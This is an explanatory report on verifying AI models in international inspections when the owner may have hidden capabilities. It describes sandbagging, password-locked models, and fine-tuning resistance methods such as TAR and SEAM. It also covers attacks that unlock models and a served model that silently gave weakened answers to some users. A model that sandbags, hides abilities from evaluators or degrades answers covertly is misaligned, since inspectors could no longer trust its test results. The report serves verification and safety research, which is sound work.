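# Inspecting AI Models That May Have Been Hardened Against Fine-Tuning by Their Owner

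## What an inspector receives and what the owner may have done to it

An inspection of an AI model is a set of tests that one party runs on a model another party built, to check a claim about what the model can do. In most inspections today, the parties broadly cooperate, as when a company lets an outside evaluator test its model before release. But in an inspection under an international agreement, the state that trained the model might gain by hiding part of what the model can do, and it would have the staff and computing power to hide it well.

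Suppose two rival states, A and B, have agreed that neither will have a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack from start to finish without human help. State A, the owner, declares that its best model cannot do this and gives state B's inspectors the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The inspectors can then run the model as often as they like, look inside it and train it further. But they cannot tell from the weights whether state A uses the same ones at home, or what state A did to them before handing them over.

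Sandbagging is performance below a model's real ability on a test, whether the developer arranges it or the model does it unprompted. State A has an incentive for its model to look less capable on dangerous-capability tests, and *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that a developer with that incentive might train a system to underperform.

### The right model, tested securely and effectively

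The fullest treatment of this situation is *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. It sets three conditions for evaluating another country's model. The model tested must be the one the owner deploys or the one that came out of a declared training run. The process must be secure for both sides, protecting the owner's weights and the inspector's test questions. The evaluation must also be effective, meaning that it measures the property it is supposed to measure.

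Scher and Thiergart see engineering solutions for authenticity and security. A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved, could compute a fingerprint of the weights during the inspection and again in the owner's data centers, and an outsider could compare the two. They consider this nearly solved in theory for basic tests, though existing chips may not withstand attack by a well-resourced state. They regard effectiveness as a long scientific project. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper, from March 2026, repeats that view and adds that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

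Security would be harder in practice than in the running case, because few states would let a rival take away their best weights. State A would more likely insist that the inspectors work inside a guarded facility. Scher and Thiergart lean toward a similar arrangement for any inspection that involves further training or examining the model's internals. It is hard to approve all the code for open-ended experiments in advance, so inspectors in a data center that both sides trust may work better than a sealed chip.

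Most work on verifying AI agreements is not about inspecting a rival's finished model. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten methods, from satellite imagery to chip tracking, for finding unauthorized training runs and data centers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Counting operations is attractive because chips are large, expensive objects that inspectors can find, but the count is only a proxy for capability. Scher and Thiergart remark that model evaluations measure progress in capability more directly.

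No published treaty or government text appears to set out how one state should evaluate another's model when the owner may be hiding something. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to continue talks on AI safety, and Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported a proposal for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, which would involve far less disclosure than exchanging weights. Two months later *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with authors from both countries, sorted the options into verification by oversight, by proof and by infrastructure, and cautioned that the mechanisms vary in maturity. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) grades audits of AI companies on four levels of assurance. It reserves the highest, meant to hold up against highly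 resourced cheaters, for uses such as verifying US-China cooperation, but says that level "appears infeasible today". Even the level below it, with full access to the company and monitoring over several years, would not satisfy a very skeptical party when the stakes are very high.

The nearest thing to a real case is a test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put the model well below the leading American ones. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the most capable US models, and finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The comparison was uneven. The evaluators switched off the closed US models' system-level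 safeguards to measure their full ability, but could run only a selection of tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it.

Moonshot also had no evident reason to make its model look weak, whereas State B would face an owner who wants a low score. Commercial developers tend to err toward overstating their models' abilities. For example, when CAISI tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, it scored lower than DeepSeek's technical report suggested, according to The Decoder's article *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

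### How training shapes the weights

Anything state A could do to its weights before handing them over is a form of training. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and picks up most of its general knowledge. Post-training is all the training that follows, which turns the predictor into something that answers questions, uses tools and refuses certain requests. According to an international scientific report described in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains come increasingly from post-training.

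Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small amount of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies prompts with good answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more common, so the trainer doesn't need to supply good answers.

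Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) use less. The trainer keeps the original table of weights *W* fixed and learns a small correction, the product of two thin tables *B* and *A*, so the layer computes with *W* + *BA*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table and a correction of rank 16, the trainer adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Both the inspector and the owner can use all of these methods. Training can teach a model to break into networks, to stop doing so, or to do so only when the prompt contains a certain phrase. The resulting file looks much the same in each case. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues put the number of weights in a modern system at hundreds of billions to trillions. Nobody can yet tell from the weights what a model can do, so inspectors have to test it.

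### Lower bounds, upper bounds and the reason to fine-tune

A lower bound is a level of capability that the model has demonstrated and may exceed. An upper bound is a supported claim that the model cannot exceed a certain level, given a stated effort to bring its abilities out. The agreement between A and B calls for an upper bound. If the inspectors get the model to break into a test network, they have settled the question against state A. If they fail, they still don't know whether another attempt would succeed.

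Tests can greatly understate what a model can do even when nobody is hiding anything. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, recount that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the memory flaws in a security benchmark. A different team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the surrounding software that supplies a model with tools and organizes its work, and it exploited 71% with one attempt at each flaw and 100% with several. The team had improved the elicitation, meaning the methods used to bring out a model's best performance, without changing the weights. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a capability claim without an account of the elicitation behind it is only a claim about a testing configuration.

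If the owner conceals what the model can do, the difficulty becomes one of principle. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that behavioral tests can expose a model that feigns an ability it lacks, but not one that hides an ability by exactly imitating a weaker model. A model that can tell exploitable code from harmless code can ignore the difference and answer as a weaker model would, but a model that cannot tell them apart has no way to fake the distinction. The theorem does not establish whether any given model could imitate a weaker one exactly. A real model may well slip, and an inspector who only asks questions is relying on such slips to detect the concealment.

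State B can get around this because it holds the weights, which let it change the model rather than only question it. Mahran's framework treats a fine-tuned model as a different agent from the original, so even an imitation that was perfect in the submitted copy may not survive the training. A model that already has a skill should need only a little training to show it, whereas a model without the skill should have to learn it from scratch. This is why supervised fine-tuning is the standard remedy for sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted method, one that recovers hidden capability from a small number of correct demonstrations.

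Tampering with a model can recover knowledge that changing its input does not. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods meant to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from a version of Llama 3, an openly available model. The model originally answered 70% of a set of questions on the subject correctly. One method, called ELM, lowered the score to 24%, about what guessing gives on questions with four options. The best of five attacks that altered only the input raised it to 38%, while the best attack that tampered with the model itself raised it to 71%. Che and colleagues also found that 16 steps of fine-tuning could be enough to reverse the effects of state-of-the-art removal methods, and so few steps are unlikely to teach a model the subject from scratch.

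Fine-tuning works best when the training examples closely resemble the test tasks, and somebody has to know the right answers. State B can assemble examples of known software flaws and of attacks that exploit them, but not of kinds of attack that no human has thought of, and Barnett and Thiergart conclude that the method fails there. This helps explain a warning from Scher and Thiergart. They write that a complete inspection regime would include proof of sufficient elicitation, a demonstration that the results would be reliable even if the developer or the model were sandbagging, and that this "may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI systems". The prospects are better for abilities that human experts also have and can demonstrate.

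Barnett and Thiergart do allow one kind of negative finding in principle. When the worry is misuse by people, inspectors can reach such a finding without discovering everything a model could do, provided they are better at drawing out its abilities than anyone who might misuse it. That standard is some help against criminals, but it is harder to meet in the running case, where the potential misuser is state A, which trained the model, knows what it did to it and may hold another version.

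### Four possible submissions

State A could be handing over any of four things.

The first possibility is that the owner hands over the weights it really uses, with no hidden abilities. The model may still refuse to help with cyberattacks, because developers routinely train models to refuse such requests. Inspectors have to get past these refusals before they can take a poor score as evidence that the model lacks the ability. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors who want an upper bound on risk also receive versions without the safeguards.

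A locked copy has the ability but shows it only under a condition that state A knows, such as a password in the prompt. State A withholds the password but need not withhold any weights. This is a problem for the scheme of comparing fingerprints, because state A can run exactly the file it submitted, using the password itself, and the fingerprints will match. The inspector then has the right model, but the evaluation still fails because it is not effective.

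In a locked and hardened copy, state A has also trained the weights so that fine-tuning, the inspectors' main tool, does not easily restore the suppressed ability and gives a weak or misleading result. State A withholds any password and probably an open version too, since a model that resists the inspectors' fine-tuning may also resist the owner's.

A substitute really lacks the ability. It might be a smaller model, or one that was never trained on the relevant material, while state A withholds the model it actually uses. Elicitation cannot help, because the substitute has no hidden ability to elicit. Tests on the substitute alone cannot distinguish it from an honestly declared model, because the deception concerns which model state A runs in its data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, noting that a verifier could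 have a perfect set of tests and still not know about hidden models that should be tested.

| Submission | What state A keeps back | Checks that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest model | Nothing | None should; the danger is a false alarm |
| Locked copy | The password or other trigger | Fine-tuning; a skill oddly weak for the declared training compute; checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from before the lock |
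| Locked and hardened copy | The trigger and probably an open version | Traces of hardening; fine-tuning on a larger budget; a skill oddly weak for the declared training compute; checkpoints from before the lock |
| Substitute | The model it really uses | Overall ability that does not fit the declared training compute; training records; proof that the inspected weights are the ones in use |

The categories in the table can overlap. If state A suppresses an ability so thoroughly that the model can regain it only by being taught it again, the locked copy is in effect a substitute. The comparison with training compute detects a substitute only if state A declares the compute used for its real model. If it instead declares the smaller run that produced the substitute, the figures will agree, and state B will have to search for an undeclared training run.

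An owner who means to cheat will also choose among these options with the inspection in mind. Baker and colleagues reason that a verification regime is about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest part, since a rational cheater will choose the violation least likely to be detected. If state B becomes very good at fine-tuning but uses no other inspection method, state A has a strong reason to harden its copy or send a substitute.

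## How a capability can be locked inside a model

Most published methods for building a locked copy were developed to protect intellectual property. A company that has paid to train a model wants it to be useless to a thief, or to a customer who breaks the license, so researchers have looked for ways to tie a model's performance to approved data or to a secret key. State B's inspectors are roughly in the thief's position, since they hold the weights and want the full capability but lack the key. Unlike the company, which doesn't mind if the thief can see that the model is locked, state A needs the lock to look like a real lack of ability.

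### Training a model to fail outside its authorized domain

Developers usually train a model to apply what it learns to new kinds of data. In *Non-Transferable Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) try to prevent this. They divide the data into a source domain, where the model should work, and an auxiliary domain, where it should fail. In their experiments, both domains contain the same ten digits or the same types of object, and only the look of the images differs. For example, one domain might contain handwritten digits on a plain background and the other digits on a colored background.

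The simpler version of their objective, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

*L* = *L*<sub>S</sub> − min(*β*, *α* · *L*<sub>A</sub>)

*L*<sub>S</sub> and *L*<sub>A</sub> are Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution is from another. Here they measure how far the model's predictions are from the correct labels, *L*<sub>S</sub> on source data and *L*<sub>A</sub> on auxiliary data. Lowering *L* therefore makes the model better on the source domain and worse on the auxiliary one. The constant *α* sets the weight of the auxiliary term, and the constant *β* caps that term. Without the cap, the auxiliary term could outweigh the source term, because the model's error on auxiliary data can grow without limit.

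Wang and colleagues saw a weakness in this version. An image classifier has a feature extractor, which turns a picture into a list of numbers describing it, and a final layer or two that turn those numbers into a label. Training could satisfy the objective by spoiling only the final layers, leaving the extractor as good as ever at describing auxiliary images. Anyone with a few labeled auxiliary images could then retrain the final layers and have the ability back. The full objective closes that route by bringing in the features:

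*L* = *L*<sub>S</sub> − min(*β*, *α* · *L*<sub>A</sub> · *L*<sub>dis</sub>)

The new factor *L*<sub>dis</sub> grows with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the features of the two domains. The MMD adds the average similarity between pairs of images within each domain, then subtracts twice the average similarity between pairs with one image from each. It is zero when the extractor produces similar features for both domains, and it rises as the features diverge. Because the two factors are multiplied, wrong answers on auxiliary data do little to improve the training objective unless the features have also separated.

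The new objective has a large effect on small tasks. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on digits with colored backgrounds also read 97.0% of plain handwritten digits correctly. Training with the new objective cut that figure to 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, while accuracy on the colored digits fell only from 91.3% to 89.2%. An owner who doesn't know which domains to forbid can have a second network generate variations on the source data and treat them all as forbidden. Wang and colleagues found that this worked nearly as well.

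One of the method's two proposed purposes was ownership verification. The owner uses source images overlaid with a faint patch as the auxiliary domain, so that the model fails on patched images and works on clean ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, the model scored 88.9% without the patch and 14.8% with it, whereas the patch barely affected an ordinary classifier. An owner who suspects theft can run patched images through the suspect's model and check for a similar drop. Six watermark-removal methods failed to remove this behavior.

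The other purpose was usage authorization, which reverses the roles. Images with the patch become the source domain, and everything else, including the same images without the patch, becomes auxiliary. A model trained this way on photographs of house numbers read 88.9% of them correctly with the patch and 9.2% without it, so the model is locked and the patch is its key. Wang and colleagues warn that a malicious trainer could use their method to plant a hidden trigger in a model and then release the model to the public.

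Wang and colleagues' model withstood fine-tuning on authorized data, but an inspector would train it on the data it fails on. Ding, Su and colleagues (2024) ran this harder test in *Non-transferable Pruning*. They gave the attacker all the weights and labeled examples from the forbidden domain. They then varied the number of examples and compared the fine-tuned locked model with a model trained from scratch on the same examples, measuring the area between the two accuracy curves. A positive area means that starting from the locked model gave the attacker an overall advantage over training from scratch. The area was positive for Wang and colleagues' method on all 20 pairs of digit sets.

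Ding and colleagues explain that a model's errors can be systematic. If it labels every 3 as an 8 and every 8 as a 3, its features still separate the two digits, and fine-tuning only has to swap the labels. They therefore add a loss term that penalizes separation. This term is the distance between the average features of different classes divided by the scatter within each class, and minimizing it makes the features of the forbidden classes overlap. At the same time, they prune the network by zeroing up to 99% of its weights and keeping those that the source domain needs.

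The area then averaged −0.54, so an attacker would usually have done better to train a model from scratch. The method did worst between house numbers and computer-generated digits, which look alike. There, the locked model still gave the attacker a clear head start. It is also doubtful that a heavily pruned model counts as locked, because no key restores the weights that pruning has set to zero, and an owner who wants the ability has to keep the original. In the running case, such a copy would be close to a substitute, and a crude one, because anyone could detect the pruning by counting the zeros.

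### Locks that open with a key

*ModelLock* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces the patch with a picture style. The owner chooses a text prompt, such as "with oil pastel", and has an image-generating model redraw 95% of the training pictures to match, keeping their correct labels. The owner leaves the other 5% unchanged but gives them a wrong label. A model fine-tuned on this mixture learns to recognize things in oil pastel and to mislabel ordinary photographs. Average accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 93.94% to 5.72%, but it was 92.28% on test pictures redrawn the same way as the training pictures. A user who wants to unlock the model needs the prompt, the image-generating model and its settings.

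The style lock accepted approximate keys. On a set of pet photographs, prompts that an attacker might guess unlocked the model to an average accuracy of 62.82%. When the owner used a customized image generator that the attacker didn't have, accuracy fell to 6.46%. Gao and colleagues argue that fine-tuning would not easily restore such a model without the private training data, but in the body of the paper they evaluate only attempts to guess the key.

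An inspector would have noticed something odd about these models anyway, because most of them scored 0.00% on CIFAR-10 when locked. A model that couldn't tell the ten kinds of object apart would get about 10% by guessing, so a model that scores zero must be avoiding the right answers. This doesn't matter to a company protecting its property, but it would discredit state A's claim.

Without the password, a password-locked language model imitates a specific weaker model, so its answers may not reveal the lock. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built such models to test evaluators' methods. Researchers know of only a few models that hide an ability without being made to, so the team made some and tried to bring out the hidden abilities without using the password. One situation they had in mind was a developer deceiving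 its auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions from regulators.

The training set has two parts. Writing *x* for a problem and *p* for the password, it is

{(*x*, weak answer)} ∪ {(*p* + *x* + *p*, strong answer)}

The problems in both parts come from the same source, and the password is the model's only cue for which kind of answer to give. For programming, the strong answers came from a version of DeepSeek Coder, with 7 billion weights, that the team had fine-tuned on solutions by GPT-4. The weak answers came from Pythia-1B, with 1 billion weights. Without further training, a model that small often makes no real attempt at the task, so the team trained it to imitate the strong model as well as it could. They then fine-tuned the original 7-billion-weight model on both parts together. The resulting model programs about as well as the strong model with the password and about as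 badly as Pythia without it. The team used much the same method to lock the ability to solve mathematics problems, explain errors in code, and answer multiple-choice questions.

Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability hidden from an evaluator if some reasonable prompt brings it out but the evaluator doesn't know that prompt. "Reasonable" rules out prompts that supply the ability themselves, such as one that includes a French–English dictionary in a test of translation. Fine-tuning can bring out a hidden capability without the right prompt, and a few good demonstrations were often enough.

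| Method | What opens it | What the owner must keep | Test against fine-tuning | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-transferable learning (Wang and colleagues) | The patch, in the authorization version; otherwise nothing by design | The patch, or an unrestricted copy | With authorized data only | Image classifiers (VGG, ResNet-50) |
| ModelLock (Gao and colleagues) | Pictures edited with the right prompt, generator and settings | All three | Main attacks guess the key | Image classifiers and object detectors |
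| Non-transferable pruning (Ding and colleagues) | Nothing by design | The unpruned model | Yes, with all weights trainable and labeled forbidden data | Image classifiers (VGG-11, ResNet-18, ResNet-50) |
| Password-locking (Greenblatt and colleagues) | The password in the prompt | The password | Yes; this was the purpose | Language models with about 7 billion weights |

ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a modern language model, so the first three rows provide little direct evidence about the model state A would submit. Password-locking is the closest to that case and is also the easiest of the four to apply to a hacking skill, because it needs only examples of weak and strong answers, and the password clearly signals which kind to give.

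The other methods need the forbidden domain to be separable from the permitted one. Photographs and oil pastels are easy to tell apart, but finding a flaw in a program draws on much the same knowledge as fixing it. Even with images, *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) tested five methods on nine collections and found that they worked poorly on the more complex ones. On Office-Home, a collection of household and office objects, Wang and colleagues' method barely reduced accuracy in the forbidden domain, which was 32.4%, against 36.9% with ordinary training. A later method did suppress the forbidden domain there, but accuracy in the permitted one fell from 66.4% to 11.6%. If state A tried to lock hacking in this way, its model would probably lose some ordinary programming ability too.

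### How well the image locks held

Hong and colleagues surveyed eleven papers on non-transferable learning and found that only three tested their method against fine-tuning on the forbidden domain. Only one of the eleven dealt with text. They then attacked five of the methods with fifteen techniques, giving the attacker a tenth of the training data, and concluded that all five were fragile.

A lock called CUTI-domain held a model's accuracy on forbidden images to about 11%. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned the model on labeled forbidden images in four standard ways. The best result was 15.9%, and that run cut accuracy on permitted images from 85% to 13%. An inspector who stopped there might have concluded that the model had no hidden ability to classify forbidden images. Yet an attack named TransNTL raised the same model's accuracy on them to 61.0%, close to the 65.7% that ordinary training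 gives, without using any forbidden images.

TransNTL exploits a side effect of the locks, which is that locked models also do poorly on permitted images that have been slightly altered, for example by blurring. The attacker takes the model's own answer for a clean permitted image and trains the model to give the same answer for altered versions of it. Fixing this weakness also unlocks the forbidden domain, and accuracy on forbidden images rose to between 44% and 64% across the five methods. Since the attack taught the model nothing about those images, most of what the model needed to handle them must still have been in the weights.

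The settings of an ordinary fine-tuning run can determine how well it works. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a CUTI-domain model on a tenth of the forbidden data and varied only the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The model reached 56% accuracy at one rate and 96% at a rate a hundred times smaller.

An attacker may be able to get past the lock by changing the model's inputs and leaving its weights alone. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising*, trained a network to alter forbidden images so that the locked model processed them like permitted ones. A second network reconstructed the original image from the altered one, and the training penalized any difference, so that an altered picture of a truck would still show a truck. They also adjusted the disguise until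 the model's confidence and the spread of its answers across classes were at their usual levels. Using 1% of the permitted data and some unlabeled forbidden images, they raised accuracy on forbidden images by up to 55.7 percentage points.

This works because the locked model can still recognize trucks in permitted pictures, so the disguise only has to keep the picture from triggering the lock. The equivalent for hacking would be to rephrase a forbidden task as an ordinary programming task. That may work against a lock triggered by the subject of a request, but it is less promising against a password lock, because rewording the request doesn't supply the password.

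### Restrictions around a served model

A developer can also limit a model without changing its weights, through the software that runs it and passes requests to it. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, shows how different the two cases are for an evaluator. Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card, which describes its tests and safeguards, that Fable would give deliberately weakened help to people doing certain kinds of AI development. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that users would get an answer without knowing it had been weakened.

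*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original passage describing Fable's silent restriction. The restriction applied to work on frontier language models, such as building the systems that pretrain them, and Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. According to the passage, Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, add steering vectors (numbers that push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction), or apply a small correction to the weights, like those LoRA produces. For hacking and biology, by contrast, Fable openly passed requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

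Researchers and developers objected at once, and Anthropic apologized and dropped the secrecy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on June 11, describes a classifier that detects such requests and sends them to an Opus model, with a notice to the user. Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's API receive a refusal that states the reason, unless they have chosen the Opus fallback. The June 25 revision lists no change to this arrangement. The reports of silent degradation were therefore right about Fable at launch but were out of date within days.

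None of this made Fable a locked model. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered to selected partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. According to the system card, Fable performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks because its classifiers route those tasks to Opus 4.8. Anyone who tested Fable's hacking ability through the public service would therefore mostly have measured that weaker model. An inspector with the weights would not have encountered the classifiers.

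Silent restrictions make an evaluator's job harder than open ones do. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* suggests that they may have appealed to Anthropic for this reason. People who try to break through safeguards usually make many attempts and learn from each refusal, but they learn much less from a slightly worse answer. The essay imagines the same approach applied to hacking, where a model appears to search a system for flaws but reports only trivial ones. An outsider would struggle to distinguish that from an honest search that found little. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* adds that a developer can switch such restrictions on and off quickly and aim them at particular users, which makes them far easier to hide than a change in training.

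State B avoids these problems only if it controls how the model runs. If state A insists on a guarded facility and also supplies the software there, the inspectors are in the same position as Fable's users. They would need to load the weights into software they have examined themselves. They should also ask for any adapters and steering vectors that state A uses when it runs the model itself, because the weights alone don't fully describe a system that depends on these additions.

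## How models are trained to resist fine-tuning

A lock alone would give state A little protection, since training on a few good demonstrations often unlocked Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models. State A would therefore also want to harden its copy so that such training fails.

Published hardening methods come from work on openly released models. A company cannot recall weights once it has released them, and anyone who downloads them can remove the usual safeguards with a few steps of fine-tuning. Researchers developed hardening methods to prevent such fine-tuning, but state A could use the same methods to deceive an inspector.

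Fine-tuning repeats one small operation many times. If *θ* stands for all the model's weights, each step replaces them as follows:

*θ* ← *θ* − *η* · *g*

The gradient *g* is the direction in which the error on the training examples grows fastest, and *η* is the learning rate. The step moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient. Each family of methods interferes with this step differently. TAR trains the model to reach starting weights from which many such steps produce no useful improvement. SEAM arranges the gradients so that steps toward a forbidden skill damage the rest of the model. Convergence-rate control makes every normal learning rate too large. Data filtering leaves the model without the relevant knowledge, so fine-tuning has to teach that knowledge from scratch.

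### Rehearsing the attack during training

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) hardened a model by repeatedly attacking it during training. They called the method Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) and applied it to a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They wanted the model to fail questions on hazardous biology, hazardous chemistry or hacking even after someone had fine-tuned it on the subject.

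TAR starts with a safeguard that need not resist fine-tuning. A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a long list of numbers. Tamirisa and colleagues assigned every token a fixed random list. They trained the model to push its representations toward these random lists on forbidden texts, and kept training it normally on other texts. This step alone cut accuracy on four-option biology questions from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning attacks brought accuracy back to 61.6% on average, so most of the knowledge was still easy to recover.

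The hardening itself is a loop, which the team ran 750 times:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on forbidden material for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Test the attacked copy on a separate batch of forbidden text.
3. Work out how to change the original weights so that the attacked copy would have done worse.
4. Work out how to change them so that the original model does well on ordinary text.
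5. Apply both changes to the original weights and discard the copy.

In symbols, the training looks for the weights *θ* that minimize

*λ*<sub>TR</sub> · E[*L*<sub>TR</sub>(attack(*θ*))] + *λ*<sub>retain</sub> · *L*<sub>retain</sub>(*θ*)

Here attack(*θ*) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over different attacks. The tamper-resistance loss *L*<sub>TR</sub> is low when the attacked model still fails on forbidden material. The retain loss *L*<sub>retain</sub> preserves the model's performance on everything else. It is the model's error in predicting ordinary text plus the squared distance between its current internal representations of that text and its representations before the loop began. The two constants *λ* weight the two losses. For biology and hacking, the team gave tamper resistance four times the weight of retention.

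Step 3 is the hard one because computing the gradient exactly would require tracking how each of the 64 attack steps depended on the starting values of billions of weights, which is impractical. TAR instead treats the attack as adding a fixed displacement *d* to the weights, so that attack(*θ*) = *θ* + *d*. It can then use the gradient at the attacked weights to update the original ones. For example, if slightly lowering a particular weight would make the attacked copy do worse, TAR lowers that weight in the original. To save more computation, the team measured the loss at several points along each simulated attack, so that one 64-step run also covered shorter attacks.

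The choice of *L*<sub>TR</sub> mattered a great deal. When the team rewarded a high error on forbidden text after the attack, the model learned to produce an enormous error for the first few attack steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Rewarding high entropy worked better, and eventually defeated the simulated attacker at every step of the attack. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its predictions over all possible next tokens. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability of token *i*, the entropy is −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log *p*<sub>i</sub>, which is highest when the model assigns every token the same probability. For a safeguard based on refusals, the team used a different loss, which rewards the attacked model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

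Tamirisa and colleagues varied the length of the simulated attacks from 8 to 64 steps and found that longer ones made the model resistant to longer real attacks. An owner can therefore use more computing power to make a model more resistant, and a state has plenty of it. One kind of real attack, which trained on permitted material before moving to forbidden material, restored accuracy on the biology questions to 58.7%. After the researchers added a short version of that attack to the simulated ones, it restored accuracy to only 29.7%. If state A knows how the inspectors plan to fine-tune the model, it can train the model to resist those methods, so state B has a reason to keep some of its methods secret.

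The owner applies TAR after pretraining. The 750 rounds involve about 48,000 simulated attack steps, which the team ran on eight high-end graphics processors, an expense any state could easily afford. The larger drawback is that accuracy on subjects the model was supposed to keep fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. A TAR model can still learn permitted subjects. Fine-tuning on economics texts raised one model's accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7% and restored almost none of its lost biology knowledge.

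### Making harmful training ruin the model

Tamirisa and colleagues noticed that when TAR withstood an attack, the attacked model had usually lost much of its general ability. They considered this acceptable because they saw keeping the model useful as the attacker's responsibility. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes a method, SEAM, that causes this loss deliberately. A model trained with SEAM works normally until someone trains it on harmful material, which damages its general ability.

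SEAM compares two gradients. Let *g*<sub>a</sub> be the gradient on harmful examples, which an attacker would follow, and *g*<sub>b</sub> the gradient on ordinary, benign examples. When the attacker takes one small step, the error on benign examples changes by approximately

−*η* · ‖*g*<sub>a</sub>‖ · ‖*g*<sub>b</sub>‖ · cos(*g*<sub>a</sub>, *g*<sub>b</sub>)

The bars denote the lengths of the gradients, and the cosine measures how closely their directions match, from 1 for identical to −1 for opposite. If the cosine is zero, the attack does not affect benign ability, to a first approximation. If it is negative, the expression is positive, so each step that improves the model on harmful material makes it worse at benign tasks. SEAM therefore uses the cosine as a loss, *L*<sub>sd</sub> = cos(*g*<sub>a</sub>, *g*<sub>b</sub>), and trains the weights to minimize it.

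An attacker who needs only a few steps would do little damage, however. SEAM adds an unlearning loss, *L*<sub>ul</sub>, which raises the model's error on harmful examples so that the attacker has further to go and does more damage on the way. A logarithm dampens this term, which could otherwise grow without limit and wreck the model before anyone attacked it. A third loss, *L*<sub>up</sub>, trains the model to answer the same harmful prompts with refusals written by GPT-4o. The complete objective is

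*L* = *L*<sub>ul</sub> + *α* · *L*<sub>up</sub> + *β* · *L*<sub>sd</sub>

with *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.01 in the main experiments. Wang and colleagues removed the terms one at a time to see what each contributed. Without the refusals, the model was close to guessing on general tests before any attack. Without the unlearning term, an attack did less damage, and without the cosine term it did almost none.

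Lowering the cosine means finding out how the gradients themselves change as the weights change. The full answer is the Hessian, a table with one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, it would have about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries. SEAM needs only the Hessian's effect along a few directions, and it can estimate that effect from ordinary gradients. To find the effect along a direction *v*, it moves the weights a tiny distance *ε* that way, computes the gradient again and takes the difference:

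*Hv* ≈ [*g*(*θ* + *εv*) − *g*(*θ*)] / *ε*

The owner applies SEAM after pretraining, and it takes little compute. Wang and colleagues used 500 training steps, with 4,000 harmful examples and 4,000 benign ones, although the cosine term roughly tripled the training time. The average score on four general tests fell only from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the model could still learn harmless tasks such as sorting news articles by topic. The owner doesn't have to foresee exactly what the attacker will use, since a model hardened with seven categories of harmful material also resisted training on seven others. The models had between 3 and 8 billion weights, and the method remains untested on very large ones.

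TAR and SEAM both hide a capability that the model acquired in pretraining. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes both methods in a common notation and concludes that neither removes the harmful knowledge already in the weights.

### Making all training unstable

Another way to resist fine-tuning is to make a model's weights hard to train without changing its behavior. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this and proved that a capable opponent can undo it.

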